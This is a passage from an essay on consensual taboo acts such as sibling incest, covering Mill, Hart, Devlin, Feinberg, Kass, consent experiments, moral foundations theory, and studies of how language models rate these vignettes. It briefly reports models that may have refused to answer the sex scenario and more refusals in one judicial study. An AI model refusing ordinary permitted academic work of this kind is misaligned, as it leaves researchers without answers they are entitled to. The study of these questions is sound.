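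Moving from "should not be banned" to "is not wrong" requires a further premise, such as that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody who could complain of it. *On Liberty* contains no such premise. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill defines a wrong act as one that a person ought to be punished for, whether by law, by public opinion or by their own conscience. By this definition, an act that neither the law nor public opinion may punish could still be wrong, because the person ought to feel guilty about it.

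In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Britain stop treating private homosexual acts between consenting men as crimes. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended this approach in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), arguing that the immorality of an act is not enough to justify punishing it. His argument also leaves open whether a consensual act can be immoral.

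Hart also answered an objection to the fourth clause of the harm-and-consent principle. Private acts may seem to harm outsiders, because some people are distressed just to know that others do them. Hart replied that if this distress counted as harm, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded, and he thought such freedom would be worthless.

### Devlin and shared morality

Hart was arguing against Patrick Devlin, an English judge who had criticized the Wolfenden committee in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. Devlin thought shared moral beliefs hold a society together as much as its political institutions do. If those beliefs weaken too far, the society falls apart, so it may use the law to protect them, much as it does against treason. Devlin would identify the shared morality by asking what an ordinary juror finds intolerable, and he took real disgust as a sign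 that toleration was reaching its limit.

Devlin pointed out that English law already punished several things adults can do in private by agreement, including sex between brother and sister. He also noted that a victim's consent is no defense to murder, and argued that consent ought to be a defense if the law existed only to protect individuals from others. Hart replied that the law may be protecting people from themselves, which he, unlike Mill, was willing to accept in some cases.

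Hart posed a dilemma for Devlin's main argument. Devlin may be predicting that societies collapse when they relax their sexual morality, which requires evidence, and he offered none. Or he may mean that a society simply is its shared morality, so any change in that morality replaces one society with another. The claim is then true by definition, but the "collapse" need not hurt anyone.

One secret night in a cabin can hardly weaken a society's morals, so Devlin's argument applies to Julie and Mark only through the general rule that would permit what they did. He would worry more about siblings raised apart who live together openly. But his argument does not show that either pair did wrong. Devlin thought the law could enforce a society's morality because people share it, whether or not it is correct. Even if he is right that the state may punish incest, a reader of the vignette still has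 to decide whether it is wrong.

### Feinberg and wrongs without victims

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses acts of this kind in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last of his four volumes on the limits of criminal law. He accepts the old legal maxim that an act does no wrong to a person who consents to it, so neither Julie nor Mark has a grievance against the other. But he thinks an act can be bad even if nobody has a grievance.

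He discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman knows that if she conceives now, her child will have a serious disability but a life worth living, and that if she waits, she will have a different child without the disability. She doesn't wait, and her child can't complain, because it would otherwise never have existed. Yet many people think she acted wrongly. If they are right, an act can be wrong without wronging anybody, and the premise Mill's followers would need to get from "should not be banned" to "is not wrong" is false.

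A defender of the harm-and-consent principle can reply that this case still involves someone's welfare, since one possible child would have had an easier life than the other. Feinberg himself distinguishes such evils from "free-floating" ones, which affect no one's welfare, and he lists taboo-breaking as a possible example of the free-floating kind. The story of Julie and Mark is also a candidate if its stipulations hold. Feinberg allows that free-floating evils may exist, but thinks they are almost never serious enough to justify a criminal penalty. His position on the law is therefore close to Hart's, but people can still condemn Julie and Mark without contradicting themselves.

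But to put sibling sex in this category, a person has to say what is bad about it. If the answer is that sex between blood relatives is degrading, both pairs of siblings are guilty, but if the answer is that it spoils a bond formed in childhood, only Julie and Mark are.

### Kass and repugnance as evidence

An act may be wrong even if nobody can say what is bad about it. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) that revulsion is not an argument but can express wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. He was writing against human cloning, but his examples included consensual incest and eating human flesh, and he denied that people's failure to justify their revulsion makes it suspect. Three years later, Haidt and his co-authors described much the same failure and took it as a sign that feeling, rather than reasoning, produces the verdict. Kass could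 agree with them about the cause and still defend the verdict, since a verdict produced by feeling can be right.

Repugnance is evidence of wrongness only if people are more likely to feel it toward wrong acts than toward acts that are merely strange, and it is strong evidence only if they are much more likely to. Critics doubt that the difference is that large. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum points to disgust's role in racism, antisemitism and the persecution of gay people, and the British bioethicist John Harris sees no necessary connection between what disgusts people and what they have good reason to call unethical. Kass concedes that people now calmly accept some things they once found abhorrent. He therefore needs a way to tell wise repugnance from unwise repugnance, and any such test would itself be a reason that people could state.

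A defender of Kass might say that repugnance, like eyesight, sometimes errs, but that people sensibly trust it until they have cause to doubt it. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck's explanation of incest aversion gives them cause. He proposed in 1891 that children who grow up together come to feel a sexual aversion to each other, which prevents inbreeding. If this aversion is the source of the repugnance, people would feel it about Julie and Mark whether or not contraception had removed the danger. The siblings raised apart had no chance to develop the aversion, so their lack of it proves little. An onlooker who recoils from them may be imagining their own brother or sister.

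### Duties that come with being a sibling

Another argument is that even if Julie and Mark gave valid consent, they did wrong because they breached a duty they have as siblings. In *Role Obligations* (1994), the philosopher Michael Hardimon describes duties that attach to social roles, including family roles that nobody chose. On this argument, a brother has a duty to his sister, because he is her brother, to keep the relationship free of sex. Her consent waives her rights over her body, but it can't waive a duty that comes with his role, so he does wrong even if she is willing. She does wrong too, because she has the same duty to him. Professional ethics has rules of this form, such as the rule that a therapist may not sleep with a patient, however willing the patient is.

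One objection is that it is unclear to whom the siblings owe this duty. If they owe it to each other, each can release the other, as with a promise. If they owe it to their parents, a defender has to explain why parents should have a say in the sex lives of their adult children. A defender could answer that the siblings owe it to no one in particular, because it is part of what being brother and sister means. Kronqvist and Elgabsi make a similar point when they complain that the story sets ideas about family and sexuality against each other. But that explains only why Julie and Mark might no longer be siblings in the full sense. A defender still has to show why siblings do wrong by becoming lovers when friends do not.

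The comparison with therapists is also weaker than it looks. Patients depend on their therapists, so their agreement may not be free. The rule protects them from that, so it can be justified by the voluntariness clause and by harm. Julie and Mark are both college students, and nothing in the story suggests that one has power over the other. The best remaining argument for the duty is probably that families work better when affection between their members can never turn into courtship, which requires a rule without exceptions. This is a serious argument, but it concerns the harm a permissive rule would do, so it no longer bypasses the harm-and-consent principle.

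The role argument applies to Julie and Mark, who presumably grew up together, but hardly at all to a brother and sister who met at thirty. It also applies to adoptive siblings who grew up together but aren't related by blood. An objection based on blood applies to the siblings who met at thirty but not to the adoptive siblings. A researcher could therefore learn which objection a person or a model relies on by varying upbringing and blood relationship separately.

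### When people count a "yes" as valid

Philosophers mostly hold that valid consent requires an autonomous decision. Ordinary people seem to require less. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) compared three people who consent: one who can weigh the pros and cons and does so, one who can but says yes without thinking, and one who can't. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one version and rated three statements, such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent". The table gives average agreement that the consent was valid, on a scale from 1 to 7.

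| Experiment | Used the capacity | Had it but did not use it | Lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with specific failings (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, people rated thoughtless consent as slightly more valid than careful consent. The pattern was similar for surgery, sex and police searches. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants thought the story was meant to suggest that thoughtlessness invalidates consent, and were disagreeing with that suggestion.

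In the second experiment, Marvin agrees to an operation that is not right for him. Depending on the version, he agrees on impulse, under peer pressure, without informing himself or because of a superstition. Participants still gave his consent about as much weight as that of a man who had thought it over. The uninformed version came closest to an exception, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experiments by Sommers also found that people often call an interaction consensual even when one side lied to get the other to agree. The ordinary idea of consent is therefore less strict about information than the second clause of the principle.

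The third experiment is the most relevant to the taboo cases because it measured consent and moral permissibility separately. Jessica is in the hospital, recovering from a procedure. Sam, who only wants the money and suspects she will regret it, asks to sell her precious bracelet. She says yes, and he sells it to Melanie, who knows none of this. When Jessica was lucid but didn't think before agreeing, people on average still rated her consent above the midpoint of the scale, but they rated the moral permissibility of Sam's sale at only 2.43 out of 7. The permissibility rating was 4.14 when she had thought carefully and 1.61 when medication had left her incapable.

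Valid consent made more difference to what other people might do about the sale. Eighty-one percent named Melanie as the bracelet's rightful owner when Jessica had thought it over, 57 percent when she had not, and 21 percent when she was incapable of doing so. Consent here mainly determines whether others may reverse the deal, which is closer to Mill's question than to whether Sam behaved well. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers give incest and adultery as examples of sex that people can consider consensual but still wrong.

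The experiment has weaknesses. Nearly half of the original 303 participants failed the attention checks. Some of those who doubted the thoughtless Jessica's consent did not believe she was lucid, although the story said she was, so they too rejected a stipulation. Sam also exploits Jessica, whereas neither Julie nor Mark exploits the other. The result shows that valid consent does not excuse an act that is bad for the person who consents, but it leaves open whether people would excuse an act that is bad for nobody. It also suggests one way to condemn Julie and Mark while accepting that both consented. They decided on the spot, for fun, and people judge acting on hasty consent more harshly.

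### How models have rated consent

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the first of these experiments to four models from that year, asking each for numerical ratings 200 times. Those models are long out of date, and the results don't show how current systems behave. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers to the scenario about sex, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis. A valid answer was a usable set of numbers, so the invalid ones could have been refusals, long-winded replies or both.

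| Who rated | Valid responses | Average consent rating | Average for the sex scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 364 | 5.70 | 5.90 |
| GPT-4 | 199 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| Gemini Pro | 122 | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| Llama 2 | 145 | 2.22 | 2.68 |

The paper is inconsistent about which models remained. Almeida and colleagues attribute the average of 4.20 to Claude 2.1 in the text, but their tables list Gemini Pro instead, and 4.20 fits Gemini Pro's averages for the three scenarios.

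Unlike the human participants, all three remaining models rated thoughtless consent significantly lower than careful consent. GPT-4 still rated it higher than the consent of someone incapable of deciding. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 showed no significant difference between those two, so their ratings depended on whether the person had thought about the decision. The models were closer to the philosophers than to the public on this point. Such a model might fault Julie and Mark while still applying the harm-and-consent principle, on the ground that a decision made for fun on vacation is not proper consent.

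Llama 2 gave consent low ratings in every scenario, even when the adults were capable and had thought carefully. Gemini Pro gave its lowest ratings to the scenario about sex, which people rated highest. These ratings are rough because each one averages responses to three statements, and the models' responses to the three agreed poorly with one another, especially Llama 2's.

A newer study, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), found low ratings of consent in much more recent models, though it varied deception rather than capacity. It gave eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Sommers's stories. A customer who wants reward points buys something he plans to give away, and the clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People say that the lie about points matters more to the customer, yet they see more consent in that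 case. Seven of the eight models also rated consent higher for the lie about points. The models' ratings were far lower than people's, at 2.08 versus 3.68 for the lie about the product and 2.42 versus 4.72 for the lie about points.

Arbel speculates that post-training makes models cautious about consent, but says the study's design can't establish this. Asking the models to answer as particular ordinary people did not remove the gap. The models were not strict in every case, however. When the story involved a fee hidden in the fine print, their average consent ratings fell between those of laypeople and people with legal training.

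*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models make a different mistake about consent, judging a victim less favorably because they had earlier agreed to something close to what was then done to them. None of the models did. They refused to answer more often when the victim had agreed to nothing, perhaps because they treated that version as more harmful. Neither this study nor Arbel's compared careful with thoughtless consent, so it is unknown whether current models give thoughtless consent less weight, as the 2023 models did.

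## Purity as a ground for moral condemnation

A person can accept that Julie and Mark both consented and that nobody was hurt, and still condemn them on grounds of purity. People who appeal to purity object to an act because they think it degrades a person or a body, whether or not it injures anybody. Surveys usually label this concern "Sanctity", and it largely overlaps with Shweder's ethics of divinity.

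Purity is a ground for moral judgment, whereas disgust is an emotion, though the two are easy to confuse. A nurse may feel disgust while cleaning an infected wound and see nothing wrong in doing so. A believer may think that breaking a fast defiles a person without feeling any disgust. The Philadelphia students were also often bothered by acts they did not condemn.

Impure acts also tend to be strange, but strangeness alone hardly makes people judge an act wrong. Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, asked Americans to rate the wrongness of 16 odd but innocent acts, such as drinking a whole cup of coffee from a stirring spoon. The average rating was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

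Someone who thinks incest is merely unconventional should not object to it in a country that allows it, but someone who thinks it is impure will usually condemn it there too. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, suggests that Turiel's theory describes the features people associate with moral violations, such as being wrong in every culture and being harmful in themselves, while moral foundations theory describes how people differ in the acts they classify as violations. So two people may agree on what a moral violation is and still disagree about whether incest is one.

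### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that people are born ready to react to a few kinds of social event, each with a quick, distinct feeling. Upbringing and culture then shape what triggers each reaction and how much it matters. Their first list was suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity. Haidt, Jesse Graham and others later split hierarchy into loyalty and authority, and Haidt then proposed liberty as a sixth foundation. The examples in the table come from vignettes by Clifford and colleagues.

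| Foundation | Group | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Individualizing | A man laughs at a disabled co-worker |
| Fairness | Individualizing | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | Binding | A coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his own |
| Authority | Binding | A woman refuses to stand for a judge |
| Purity (Sanctity) | Binding | A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body |
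| Liberty | Added later | A man forbids his wife any clothing he has not approved |

Care and fairness protect individuals, while the three binding foundations hold groups together. Supporters of the theory trace purity to the need to avoid infection, which spreads through food and sex. That would explain why so many purity rules are about eating, sex and corpses. It would also explain why stipulating that an act is harmless does so little to soften condemnation, since a reaction that evolved to keep people away from human flesh may persist even when they are told that Jennifer cooked it thoroughly.

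The theory became famous for the claim that American liberals care much more about the individualizing foundations than about the binding ones, while conservatives value all five more equally (as summarized in Kirgis, 2025, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*). Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported this result in 2009. Much of the evidence came from asking people how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong. Graham and his co-authors conceded that such answers reveal people's theories about their own judgments, which may not match the judgments they make.

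Another problem is that, for one Sanctity item in the questionnaire that grew out of this work, respondents are asked whether chastity is an important virtue. A liberal who says no gets a lower purity score, but may still be appalled by the man with the chicken.

Clifford and colleagues asked people to judge concrete acts and again found a political difference, but it was small. Conservatism correlated at 0.23 with condemning the Sanctity violations. This was the strongest link with politics for any foundation, but ideology still accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between people. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2019) followed people over time and found that their politics predicted their later moral foundations, but not the reverse.

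### Evidence that purity works apart from harm

Haidt and Hersh (2001) come closest to the subject of consensual taboo acts. They interviewed liberals and conservatives about homosexual sex, unusual forms of masturbation, and consensual incest between an adult brother and sister. Conservatives condemned more and drew on a wider range of moral concerns, but the political gap was mostly about homosexuality and nearly vanished for incest. In both groups, people's feelings about an act predicted whether they condemned it, but their perceptions of harm did not.

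Liberals and conservatives differ only slightly on incest, so a person's politics do little to predict how they will judge Julie and Mark, even though conservatives put more weight on purity overall. The finding about harm is less certain, because Stanley and colleagues later found that condemnation was linked to perceived risk.

In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) studied whom an act affects. They noticed that typical harm stories involve a victim, while typical purity stories involve someone who does something to himself. To separate the kind of act from its target, they wrote descriptions of harming another person, harming oneself, defiling another person and defiling oneself. Defiling included acts such as exposure to bodily fluids. Each of the 331 participants in the first experiment read four acts of a single type, either all deliberate or all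 accidental. They rated how wrong the act was or how immoral the person was, and then how unnatural, disgusting, damaging and infuriating they found the act. The researchers averaged the ratings for unnaturalness and disgust into an impurity score, and those for damage and anger into a harmfulness score.

On a seven-point scale, acts against oneself averaged 4.4 for impurity and 3.9 for harmfulness. Acts against others averaged 4.9 for impurity and 4.8 for harmfulness, which is not a significant difference. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.76), so the researchers also analyzed the part of each that the other could not predict. In that analysis, harming oneself scored as more impure than harmful, and defiling somebody else as more harmful than impure.

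More conservative participants judged acts more harshly overall, especially acts against oneself. Surprisingly, conservatism predicted judgments of harmful and impure acts about equally well. Liberals and conservatives in this experiment therefore differed mainly over whether what people do to themselves is a moral matter, which is close to Mill's question about the limits of society's power.

In their two experiments, Chakroff and colleagues also found that intent mattered less for acts against oneself, and that people judged such acts more harshly when asked about the person's character than about the act. If this extends to Julie and Mark, asking what kind of people they are may draw more condemnation than asking what they did. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017) later ran three studies, reported in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, and found that judgments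 of purity violations are relatively more sensitive to how an act affects the person who does it.

Chakroff and colleagues point out that consensual incest need not have a victim, and that people who commit impure acts are often the only ones affected. That would put Julie and Mark closer to a person who defiles himself than to one who attacks somebody, but this is a guess, because the experiment included no acts that two people agree to do together.

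The impurity score is also imprecise because it combines disgust with unnaturalness, and a person can call an act unnatural simply because it is bizarre. Deliberately hurting oneself is stranger than hurting an enemy, and that alone might raise the score.

### Impure or just strange

In 2015, Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued that researchers across the field had compared severe, familiar harms with purity violations that were much odder and usually milder. People may therefore judge the two differently because of how severe or strange the acts are. On this view, the experiments had found an effect of the stories researchers chose to write, not a separate purity mechanism.

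Graham replied that Gray and Keeney needed to do more than find a flaw in the stories. They also had to show that the differences in judgment disappear when the acts are equally odd and severe, and Graham argued that they had not. This seems logically right, though both sides still have to make a fair comparison. One way to do so is to write harmful acts that are also bizarre. In an experiment that did this, people distinguished between small and large versions of a harmful act whether it was ordinary or bizarre, but made little distinction between small and large purity violations. This result counts against the idea that purity is only strangeness.

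In the ratings that Clifford and colleagues collected, Sanctity violations averaged 2.8 for wrongness, the highest of any foundation, while Loyalty violations had the lowest average, at 2.0. Gray and Keeney's complaint that purity violations are too mild therefore does not apply to this set, though it may apply to earlier ones. Gray and Keeney's complaint about oddness still applies, because sex with a frozen chicken is much odder than drinking coffee from a spoon.

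Part of the dispute is about what "harm" means. An essay defending moral foundations theory on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology accuses Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch". It says they test the weak claim that harm is central to moral judgment, defining harm so broadly that it includes offenses against groups, institutions and the spirit, and then declare that they have confirmed the strong claim that all moral concerns come down to harm. The essay also says they caricature moral foundations theory by treating the foundations as sealed biological modules.

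The objection about breadth is a good one, because if damage to the soul is a harm, a person who says that incest defiles the soul is appealing to both harm and purity, and no experiment can test one against the other. Anyone who classifies the reasons that people or models give therefore has to decide beforehand whether spiritual damage counts as harm or purity. Under the harm-and-consent principle it has to count as purity, because otherwise the principle would forbid anything that anyone considered a sin.

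Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues have since examined the concept of purity itself. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023), they reviewed how researchers use the word and found about nine meanings, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these meanings share only the absence of obvious harm to another person. If so, purity cannot be a single source of moral judgment and is better seen as a loose set of themes that people use when they talk about morality.

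Clifford and colleagues found some evidence that purity is a coherent category. When 416 people rated every vignette, those who judged one Sanctity item harshly tended to judge the others harshly too, and 14 of the 17 items formed a single statistical cluster. But Clifford and colleagues chose only physically disgusting items and deliberately left out insults to sacred objects such as crosses and flags. The cluster therefore can't show that all nine meanings of purity belong together, though it may show that one of them is coherent.

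Whether purity is one thing or nine matters little in the case of Julie and Mark, because people say that incest is unnatural or degrading and may mean this as a reason to condemn it. The dispute matters more when a researcher adds up answers about different acts and calls the total "purity".

### How the vignettes were built

The Moral Foundations Vignettes are now commonly used to obtain such a total from people and language models. Clifford and colleagues wanted short, comparable descriptions of concrete acts that each violate only one foundation. The final set has 116 moral violations, 17 of them for Sanctity, and the 16 merely odd acts for comparison. Each description is one sentence of roughly 14 to 17 words and begins "You see", so that readers imagine themselves as witnesses.

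The researchers recruited 616 Americans aged 18 to 40 from an online panel, in three waves, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each person rated 14 to 16 vignettes, so each vignette had about 30 raters. They rated how wrong each act was from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), then chose the main reason it was wrong from a list with one entry per foundation, or answered that it was not morally wrong. The researchers kept a vignette only if at least 60 percent of raters chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 percent chose any other single foundation.

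In the second study, the researchers checked which vignettes clustered with others of the same foundation and recommended 90 of them, including ten for Sanctity. They left out the one about a family that eats its dog, because people's ratings of it also correlated with their ratings of cruelty to animals. This suggests that some readers saw the dog as a victim, although a car had already killed it.

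The list of reasons described purity violations as "degrading or disgusting acts", so a rater who felt only disgust had no other option that fit. It described harm as unkindness or causing pain to another, which leaves out damage to oneself and risk. Only 3 percent of raters chose harm for a marriage between first cousins, but some of the others may have been thinking of the couple's future children.

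Beginning each sentence with "You see" also changes the acts by adding a witness. The man with the chicken is alone in the original story, and an act that is harmless in private may offend someone who sees it. The vignettes also have no room for stipulations such as the two kinds of contraception, the secrecy or the happy ending, so a reader who imagines harm is not contradicting the text.

The raters were not nationally representative, though Kirgis describes them that way. The sample had no one over 40, and quotas set its political balance. With about 30 raters per item, an average could easily be off by a few tenths of a point.

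### What the Sanctity items describe

The table groups the Sanctity items by who or what the act is done to. It omits one sexual item that gives no ages. An asterisk marks the ten items that Clifford and colleagues recommend.

| Type of act | Sanctity items |
|---|---|
| Done alone | A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it\*; a man orders a sex doll that looks like his secretary\*; a man searches the trash for women's underwear\*; a college student drinks until she vomits |
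| On a corpse | A woman has intimate relations with a dead loved one\*; a morgue worker eats pizza off a body\*; a remote tribe eats its dead\* |
| Involving animals | A man in a bar watches people having sex with animals on his phone\*; a family eats its dead dog |
| Imposed on other people | A teenager urinates in a wave pool; a teenager secretly uses a stranger's toothbrush; a woman burps and farts loudly at a food truck; a drunk elderly man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar\* |
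| Between adults who may consent | First cousins marry\*; a gay man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink\*; a very drunk woman makes out with several strangers on a bus |

Some of these items could go in another row. Anybody in the bar can refuse the drunk man's offer, for instance. Even the last row has only one clear case of consent. Nobody has yet accepted the offer from the man in the gay bar, and the woman on the bus may be too drunk to consent. The cousins have agreed to marry and are presumably sober, but their elaborate wedding is public, and many countries allow such marriages. None of the items describes two adults who break a strong taboo in private, by agreement, and without hurting anyone.

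The human ratings do not follow any simple rule about harm or consent. The cousins' wedding averaged 2.7, nearly "very wrong", though 16 percent of raters said it was not morally wrong. The teenager in the wave pool averaged 3.4, and no rater said the act was not morally wrong, as might be expected with other people swimming in the pool. The sex doll had the lowest Sanctity average, 1.5, although the chicken, another solitary act with an object, averaged 3.0. A high Sanctity score can therefore reflect objections to acts with obvious victims as well as to victimless ones.

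Researchers who use only some of the Sanctity items may leave out even the one about the cousins' wedding. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, where they tested models on six Sanctity items. They acknowledge that they did not check whether models connect each vignette with the same moral principle as people do.

Two raters can have nearly the same average Sanctity score but judge consensual acts very differently. The human average for the ten recommended items is 2.83. Suppose one rater matches the human average on eight of them but sees nothing wrong with the cousins' wedding or the offer in the gay bar. That rater scores 2.30. A second rater, who is half a point more lenient than the human average on every item, scores 2.33 but still rates the cousins' wedding at 2.2, a little worse than "somewhat wrong". To tell such raters apart,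 a researcher has to report the answers item by item.

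## How models judge the classic cases

A verdict on a single story, like a total Sanctity score, is hard to interpret. A model that calls sex between the siblings Julie and Mark wrong may be responding to a risk of harm, to doubts about their consent, or to the taboo itself. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher needs several stories that differ in one respect at a time.

### Separating harm, consent and taboo

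Suppose a model rates how wrong each story is. A simple equation can describe its ratings:

W = a + b(harm) + c(lack of consent) + d(taboo)

W is the rating. Harm is 1 if the act hurts someone and 0 if it doesn't. Lack of consent is 1 if someone involved has not validly consented, and taboo is 1 if the act breaks a strong social prohibition. The number a is the rating of an act with none of these features, and b, c and d are the amounts each feature adds.

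Under the harm-and-consent principle, a taboo doesn't matter in itself, so a model that follows the principle should have a d near zero. If a model shows purity-like condemnation, its d should be positive, meaning that it rates the taboo act as worse even when harm and consent stay the same.

The table uses invented ratings to show the calculation. Three imaginary models rate stories about two adults who spend one night together, on a scale from 0 (not wrong) to 10 (extremely wrong).

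| Story | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, both willing, nobody hurt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strangers, both willing, one suffers badly afterward | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Strangers, one agrees only because of a serious lie, nobody hurt | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Siblings, both willing, nobody hurt | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For all three models, a is 1, b is 4 − 1 = 3 and c is 6 − 1 = 5. From the siblings' story, d is 1 − 1 = 0 for Model A and 4 − 1 = 3 for Models B and C.

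Models B and C look the same until the researcher asks how much harm the siblings' night did, from 0 to 1. Model B answers 0, while Model C answers 1 because it predicts that such a night would ruin the relationship. If the researcher replaces the stipulated harm with Model C's own estimate, the equation becomes 4 = 1 + 3 + d, so d is 0 and nothing is left for the taboo to explain. Model C is applying the harm-and-consent principle, but it doesn't accept the story's claim that nobody was hurt. Doubts about consent can have the same effect. If Model C accepted that claim but put the lack of consent at 0.6, that would add 5 × 0.6 = 3 points, and d would again be 0.

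A careful study would therefore report d twice, once using the stipulated facts and once using the model's own estimates. In the first figure, condemnation that comes from doubting the stipulated facts is wrongly counted as concern for purity. The second can understate concern for purity, since a model may report harm only because it has already condemned the act, as some of Royzman's students may have done.

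Even if d remains positive after both calculations, it may not reflect purity. A model that only repeats the rule against incest would have a positive d, and so would one that treats sex between siblings as a breach of their duty to each other. The equation also assumes that the features' effects add up, which they cannot do near the top of the scale. Model B would have to rate an act with all three features 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 12 out of 10. The taboo will therefore seem to matter less in stories that already score high without it, so mild stories make a better comparison.

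The equation also requires a model to have reasonably stable ratings. Wasson and colleagues tested a weaker condition, that a model can rank moral violations. If a model picks a purity violation as worse than a cruel act, the cruel act as worse than a disloyal one, and the disloyal one as worse than the purity violation, no set of W values can fit its choices. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of violations and measured the probability each model assigned to either answer. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60.

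In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fit a single ranking if even a slight preference in each pair counts. Only eight sets fit when every preference had to have at least 90 percent probability, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping which violation came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. Purity had the least consistent position, ranking as the worst violation in some sets and the least bad in others. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged all the choices, four of the five models seemed to have an orderly ranking, with purity second or third of seven.

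The models in that study answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models follow the basic rules of rational choice, including this one, more closely when they reason before answering. Still, an estimate of d based on one wording and one order of presentation is of little use.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of matched ratings like those in the invented example. The available evidence consists of a few recorded votes and some ratings of the original stories, which have no matching versions without the taboo.

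### An early test on GPT-4

In *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) gave GPT-4, a model now long out of date, seven stories from the dumbfounding literature: the chicken, the dead dog, the flag, the broken promise, the eaten corpse, an incestuous kiss and Heinz's dilemma. They told the model to play a graduate student taking part in a study, rate each act from 0 to 100, and justify the rating.

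Bonnay and Enguehard describe GPT-4 as more severe than people but warn that the two sets of numbers measure different things. GPT-4 rated how wrong each act was, while the human figures are the percentages of people who thought someone should stop the actor. Comparing how the stories rank is safer, and GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with the human figures.

GPT-4 gave the man with the chicken a rating of 95, on the grounds that the act was abnormal, unsanitary, contrary to social norms, and disrespectful to oneself and the animal. It also cited food poisoning. When the researchers replied that the behavior was gross but harmed no one, GPT-4 lowered its rating to 89. It accepted that there was no clear victim but cited food poisoning again, although the man cooks the chicken before he eats it.

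The six-point drop is weak evidence that harm to others contributed little to the rating. The reply gave the model no new information, since its first justification already included the point that the act did no direct harm to another person. The model may have shifted its rating slightly toward the view of the person arguing with it. Changing the story so that the act hurt somebody would have been a better test of how much harm mattered.

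### Whether an act is bothersome or harmful

Later models judged these acts less harshly. The preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged harmless taboo scenarios much as people did, but slightly more leniently. The models condemned the acts less and were less inclined to say that someone should prevent them. How lenient they seem depends on the comparison group, since the students in Philadelphia were far more permissive than the poorer adults there.

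The preprint's main finding is that each model's bothersomeness ratings for the acts predicted its wrongness ratings, but its harm ratings did not. The researchers treat bothersomeness as an analogue of an emotional reaction. Haidt and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whereas harm was the better predictor in the permissive groups. The three models therefore gave fairly lenient verdicts but showed a pattern typical of people who condemn the acts.

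In the equation, this looks like a small b and a positive d, but the stories could produce the same result. They are designed so that nobody gets hurt. If a model therefore rates the harm in every story near zero, those ratings cannot predict its wrongness ratings, even if its judgments depend almost entirely on harm. Adding stories in which someone is hurt would show whether wrongness ratings rise with harm.

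It is also unclear what it means when a model rates how much an act would bother it. In people, discomfort and condemnation can differ, as the Philadelphia students showed. If a model's two ratings never differ in this way, both questions may measure only its judgment of whether the act is wrong, and the correlation between the ratings would then be real but uninformative.

A stronger test would change the supposed emotion and check whether the verdict changes too. Tak and colleagues compared two ways of inducing emotion in language models, mainly the small model Qwen3-4B. They either described an emotional state in the prompt or added a numerical pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity. The model never chose to gamble when the prompt described even mild fear. Adding the pattern for fear made it more cautious, but its choices still depended on how much it could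 win.

The difference matters because a prompted model may reason about what a frightened person would do and then imitate that behavior. In the dead dog case, the second method would test whether raising disgust also raises condemnation while the model's estimate of harm stays the same. If it did, that would be better evidence that something like disgust contributes to the verdict.

According to the preprint, patterns of human moral intuition can emerge from language data alone. But all three models had gone through post-training, so these patterns may come partly from people's ratings of earlier replies.

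In the preprint's second study, GPT-5 acted as an agent. It consistently condemned the questionable acts but often complied when someone asked for help with them. It always refused in a control scenario where the user's purpose was explicitly malicious.

### Six models vote on incest

The preprint does not detail the models' arguments about consensual incest. Some public transcripts do, though they are better as illustrations than as measurements. They come from the AI Roundtable, a website run by Opper, which sells access to many models through a single gateway. According to Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable*, a user writes a question, sets the possible answers and chooses the models. In a debate, each model first answers alone. If they all agree, the session ends. Otherwise, each model sees the others' names, votes and arguments, then answers again.

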